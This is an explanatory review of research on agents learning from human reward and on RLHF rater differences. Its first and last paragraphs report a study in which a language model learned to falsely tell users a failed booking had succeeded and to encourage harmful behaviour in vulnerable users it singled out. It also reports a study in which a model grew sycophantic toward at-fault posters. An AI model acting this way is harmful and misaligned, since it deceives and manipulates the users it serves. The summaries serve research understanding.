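In an earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, a booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, and users tended to give poor ratings if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on whether the user should travel. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage harmful behavior in users who rewarded encouragement, even when only 2% of users did so, while still giving the others appropriate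 advice. It could identify the users who rewarded encouragement because their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

A model that cannot identify which users want approval may become more approving of everyone. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users and varied how many of them privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and the community decides whether they were at fault. For every increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers in training, the share of at-fault posters whose behavior the model endorsed rose by 3 to 4 points. Asking for an honest answer reduced the effect only slightly. In runs with the usual share of validation-seekers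 or more, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when the post asked for honesty and by 13 when it did not.

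## How trainers differ and how their reward depends on the learner

There was a wide split between trainers that the averages from 2012 don't show. In a footnote, Knox and colleagues give the scores after nine blocks of training for the 79 agents in the second experiment. Twenty-three agents cleared between 0 and 1 lines per game, 47 cleared more than 100, and only 2 cleared between 5 and 20.

Much of this gap probably comes from how Tetris works. Clearing 100 lines takes at least 250 pieces. An agent that can't keep the stack down loses after a few dozen pieces, while one that plays somewhat better can survive for hundreds. Because a small difference in what agents have learned can produce a huge difference in score, the two clusters of scores don't necessarily reflect two kinds of trainer.

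Misbehavior probably also contributed. Only 3 of the 19 Greedy trainers fell short of the 10-line standard, so at least 20 of the 23 worst agents almost certainly came from the 60 that misbehaved. But agents also fail without misbehaving. Knox and Stone looked again at the 27 people in the first experiment who knew they were teaching (*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, 2014). These trainers' agents always took the greedy action, and 8 of the 27 still could not clear 10 lines a game.

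It is unclear how much of the difference in trainers' scores was due to skill. Each person trained one agent once, so a low score could come from poor judgment, an unlucky start or the agent's programmed behavior. These causes are especially hard to separate in the Reactive group, because a trainer who gave little feedback got an agent that misbehaved more. If each person had trained several agents, the researchers could have checked whether the same people kept failing.

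### Age, gender and what trainers want

A much larger study compared trainers by age and gender. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam train TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario Bros. The visitors were 6 to 72 years old, and 352 of them were children. Up to four people, usually family or friends, sat in the same room and each trained an agent for 15 minutes. Some saw a leaderboard ranking the group's agents. The researchers also told some visitors that the agent would learn from their facial expressions, although it used only their key presses.

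The leaderboard slightly increased feedback (p = 0.05), but direct comparisons showed no significant differences in how well the agents played. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, then ran an analysis with more factors and found that the leaderboard improved the agents' performance (p = 0.035). Telling people to use facial expressions made agents trained by female visitors perform worse, especially when the trainers were under 13 (p = 0.008).

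The evidence for the effect in young girls is weak. One of the added factors was the game level that the agent usually reached, which depends on the training, so this analysis has the same kind of selection problem as the analysis limited to successful Tetris trainers. The researchers could also combine age, gender, level and condition in many ways, and some combinations would look significant by chance. Even if the effect is real, it concerns one distracting instruction and doesn't show that girls are worse trainers than boys.

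The museum data support the idea that a game can create clusters. Final scores fell into three groups, which Li and colleagues attribute to the scoring rules, under which finishing a level earns 100 points and a coin or a defeated monster earns 1. The agents' scores also rose early in training and then fell. The researchers noticed that people who had taught Mario to run to the right often moved on to more complex behavior, such as picking up mushrooms, which earns no points. To teach this, they first had to break Mario's habit of running right. These trainers scored poorly, but they may have been making progress toward what they wanted.

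### What silence means

Trainers who want the same behavior can still give feedback differently. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues asked university students and amateur dog trainers to teach an animated dog to chase rats away from a cornfield. Rats appeared at twelve points around the field, and the dog could run in four directions. The researchers classified trainers by how they usually responded to right and wrong moves.

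| Strategy | After a right move | After a wrong move | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

The counts add up to 227, but only 169 people took part in the two studies, so some probably appear more than once. Even so, the reward-focused strategy was clearly common. Silence from trainers who used it usually meant disapproval, but a TAMER agent would learn nothing from that silence.

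This can lose a lot of information. Suppose a trainer stays silent after 10% of right moves and 90% of wrong ones. If the agent initially considers a move equally likely to be right or wrong, it should consider the move 90% likely to be wrong after a single silence. If the trainer is punishment-focused and has the opposite habits, the agent should instead consider the move 90% likely to be right.

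Loftin and colleagues designed an algorithm that infers the trainer's strategy during training. Once explicit feedback has shown which way the dog should run for one rat, the algorithm checks whether the trainer tended to be silent after right moves or wrong ones. It then interprets silence about the other rats accordingly. In a study with 43 people from dog-training forums, it learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that did not infer the strategy (p < 0.01). In the other study, that simpler version had learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, while an algorithm that ignored silence, as TAMER does, did so in 17%.

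In the Pac-Man experiment by Cederborg and colleagues, treating silence as approval worked best, whereas most of the silence in the rat task probably meant disapproval. These results are compatible because silence can mean different things in different settings. A designer who fixes one meaning in advance will misread some trainers. TAMER avoids this mistake, but only by discarding the information in silence.

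### A shared preference for reward

Most trainers do share a habit of rewarding more than they punish. Knox and Stone added up the feedback from the 27 Tetris teachers and from 19 people who had trained an agent on mountain car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Of these 46 people, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 include all eight whose Tetris agents failed, so good play can't fully explain the pattern. In an earlier study by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people also gave reward more often than punishment early in training, when their agents were at their worst.

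The size of this bias varies. About 52% of the feedback in the museum was positive, compared with about 70% in Thomaz and Breazeal's whole experiment.

Extra reward does little harm to a TAMER agent, which only compares the actions available at the moment. It can ruin an agent that adds up future reward. Imagine that an agent can walk in a circle and that the trainer's reward for doing so averages 0.5 per step. With a discount factor, γ, of 0.99, circling forever is worth

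$$0.5 + 0.99(0.5) + 0.99^2(0.5) + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.99} = 50$$

Reaching the goal ends the attempt and stops the reward. Even if the trainer sends 5 for the final step, an agent standing next to the goal would do better to turn around and keep circling. With γ at 0.7, however, the circle is worth only about 1.7, so the agent would take the final step. With γ at 1, any circle with a positive total is worth an infinite amount, and no reward for reaching the goal can exceed that. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

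They first tested it with reward models from the 19 mountain-car trainers. A reinforcement learner tried to maximize the reward predicted by each model, using various discount factors. With all 19 models at γ = 1, and with 18 of them at γ = 0.99, performance was the worst possible, as the car never reached the top within the 400 steps allowed. Agents with these high discount factors collected more predicted reward than those with low ones, so they failed at the task despite doing well at the objective they had been given.

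One weakness of this test was that the 19 people had trained short-sighted agents and might have given different reward to an agent that planned ahead. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live experiment in which paid online workers taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells. They randomly assigned the workers to agents with discount factors of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, with 7 to 10 in each group.

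Success fell as the discount factor rose. Agents with γ = 0 reached the water all five times much more often than those with γ = 1, a significant difference despite the small groups (p = 0.0006). Of the 42 reward models people produced, 35 contained at least one circuit that would trap an agent with γ = 1.

### Two ways out of the circle

One remedy is to make the agent short-sighted, as TAMER does. The drawback is that the trainer has to judge each of the agent's steps, and the agent learns which steps she likes but not what goal they are meant to serve.

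The other remedy is to treat the task as continuing. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start and counts the reward it earns there as a result of what it did before, so finishing no longer cuts it off from reward. Adding the same amount to every reward in a continuing task also leaves the best behavior unchanged, so a generous trainer does less damage.

Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment this way with 20 to 23 people per group. Agents now did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. Planning ahead helped after training. When the researchers blocked the usual route to the water, 9 of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99 found another way, while none with γ below 0.9 did. Some of the far-sighted agents seem to have learned where the goal was.

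This remedy worked because the agent could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which would be impossible in a large task. When the researchers used an algorithm that mostly updated cells near the agent, success fell sharply (p = 0.0001). They suspect that the agent rated cells where it had already received reward above cells it had never considered. They recommended short-sighted learning for practical applications and continuing tasks for research.

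### How trainers adapt to the agent

In the live grid experiment, trainers' habits also changed with the agent's discount factor, γ. Every trainer gave mostly positive reward when γ was 0, but most gave mainly negative reward when it was 0.99 or 1. One person training an agent with γ = 0.9 complained that the robot hardly responded to reward and that only punishment worked.

Knox and Stone suggest that high discount factors both pushed trainers to punish more and weeded out those who were too generous. Weeding out can't be the full explanation, because the shift toward punishment appeared among all trainers, not just the successful ones. Since the researchers assigned discount factors at random, this is good evidence that a learning algorithm can change how people train it. However, trainers adapted only partly, since half of those who gave mainly negative reward still created positive circuits.

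TAMER avoids those circuits but assumes that the trainer's function H(s,a) stays the same regardless of how the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green squares. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a needlessly long detour around them, and a good dog took the best route.

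The researchers told each person which kind of dog they had and showed examples. The dog then behaved as described for two rounds, whatever feedback it received. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared feedback on the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 (strongest punishment) to 50 (strongest reward).

| Behavior in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
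|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. Feedback after bad behavior differed significantly from feedback after alright or good behavior (p < 0.01 for each). A single fixed value for the step can't explain this difference. The labels "bad", "alright" and "good" may have strengthened the effect, since they gave people expectations before the dog moved.

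MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people reward an action according to its advantage, which is how much better it is than what the agent would normally do:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

π is the agent's current policy, its way of choosing actions. Q is the return expected from taking action a and then following that policy, and V is the return expected from following the policy from the start. Suppose the route through the green has a return of 2, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour's advantage is then 6 − 2 = 4 for a bad dog and 6 − 10 = −4 for a good dog.

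Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an estimate of this advantage and uses it to make the chosen action more or less likely. A trainer can then reward an action less as the agent adopts it, without implying that the action has become worse. Given the same feedback, a TAMER agent would lower the reward it predicts for that action and might eventually switch to a worse action.

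The advantage formula doesn't fit the results perfectly, though. An alright dog that takes the detour again is doing what it normally does, so the advantage is 0 and the formula predicts neutral feedback. People punished it instead, and their feedback was significantly below zero (p < 0.01). They may have been comparing the dog's choice with the best route as well as with its past behavior, or losing patience with a dog that ignored their feedback.

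If Tetris trainers judge in the same way, a run of terrible moves would lower a trainer's expectations, and she might then reward a mediocre placement that she would have punished a minute earlier. The agent would get inconsistent labels even if the trainer were paying close attention. This is a third possible reason why misbehaving agents learned less in 2012, though nobody has tested it.

### Reward as a message

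Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, argue that people use reward to tell the learner which actions are right and expect it to understand. Positive circuits would make little sense if trainers were using reward as an incentive instead.

In one experiment, 39 people responded to 24 separate moves by different virtual dogs, which had to follow a path home without entering a garden. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that would let a dog gain by going around in a loop. Ho and colleagues assessed this using people's own opinions of which combinations of treats, praise, scolding and shocks a dog would like, so these 36 had created loops that they themselves thought a dog would enjoy.

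The bias toward reward can't fully explain the loops, because people in this experiment used reward and punishment about equally. They created loops by rewarding correct steps along the way. When other participants trained a single dog that improved over time, they gradually reduced their reward for correct steps, but they still gave some after the dog had performed perfectly for seven rounds.

This supports TAMER's design, which does not add up human reward. It also reveals a problem, because TAMER depends on the trainer's feedback to rank actions correctly. Fifteen of the 39 people gave feedback that does this, rewarding correct moves and punishing incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. A TAMER agent trained this way would learn to stay out of the garden, but little in the feedback would favor going forward over going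 back.

Trainers also have to guess what the agent has learned. Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of learning. People's estimates of progress closely followed the robots' actual progress, but their explanations were less reliable. They often described the robots as planning ahead or weighing outcomes. In an earlier interview study, one person thought the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward function did not include safety.

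This matters for TAMER because the method relies on the trainer's forecasts. If she thinks the agent has a plan, she may reward a move that only makes sense as part of that plan. The evidence is indirect, since the people in these studies watched without giving feedback. Some questions, such as what knowledge the robot had, also encouraged them to see the robots as thinking.

### Differences between RLHF raters

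RLHF has to deal with differences between people on a larger scale, because many raters usually contribute to one reward model. The standard method converts the gap between two answers' predicted rewards into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If 60% of raters always prefer answer A and 40% always prefer B, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41 in favor of A. The model would learn the same gap if every rater were unsure and chose A 60% of the time. Without information about who gave each rating, it can't distinguish a divided group from an uncertain one. Training for higher reward then favors A for everyone.

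One response is to make the raters more alike. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues did this in 2025 by teaching people to compare paths in the way the algorithm assumed. Their method addresses differences in how people express preferences but isn't meant to remove differences in what they want, so pooling raters who want different things is still a problem. In 2026 experiments by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, for example, some simulated users' wish for validation affected how the model judged other people.

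Learning each rater's preferences separately would avoid this averaging, but a model could then target the people who reward harmful behavior. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model that did this.
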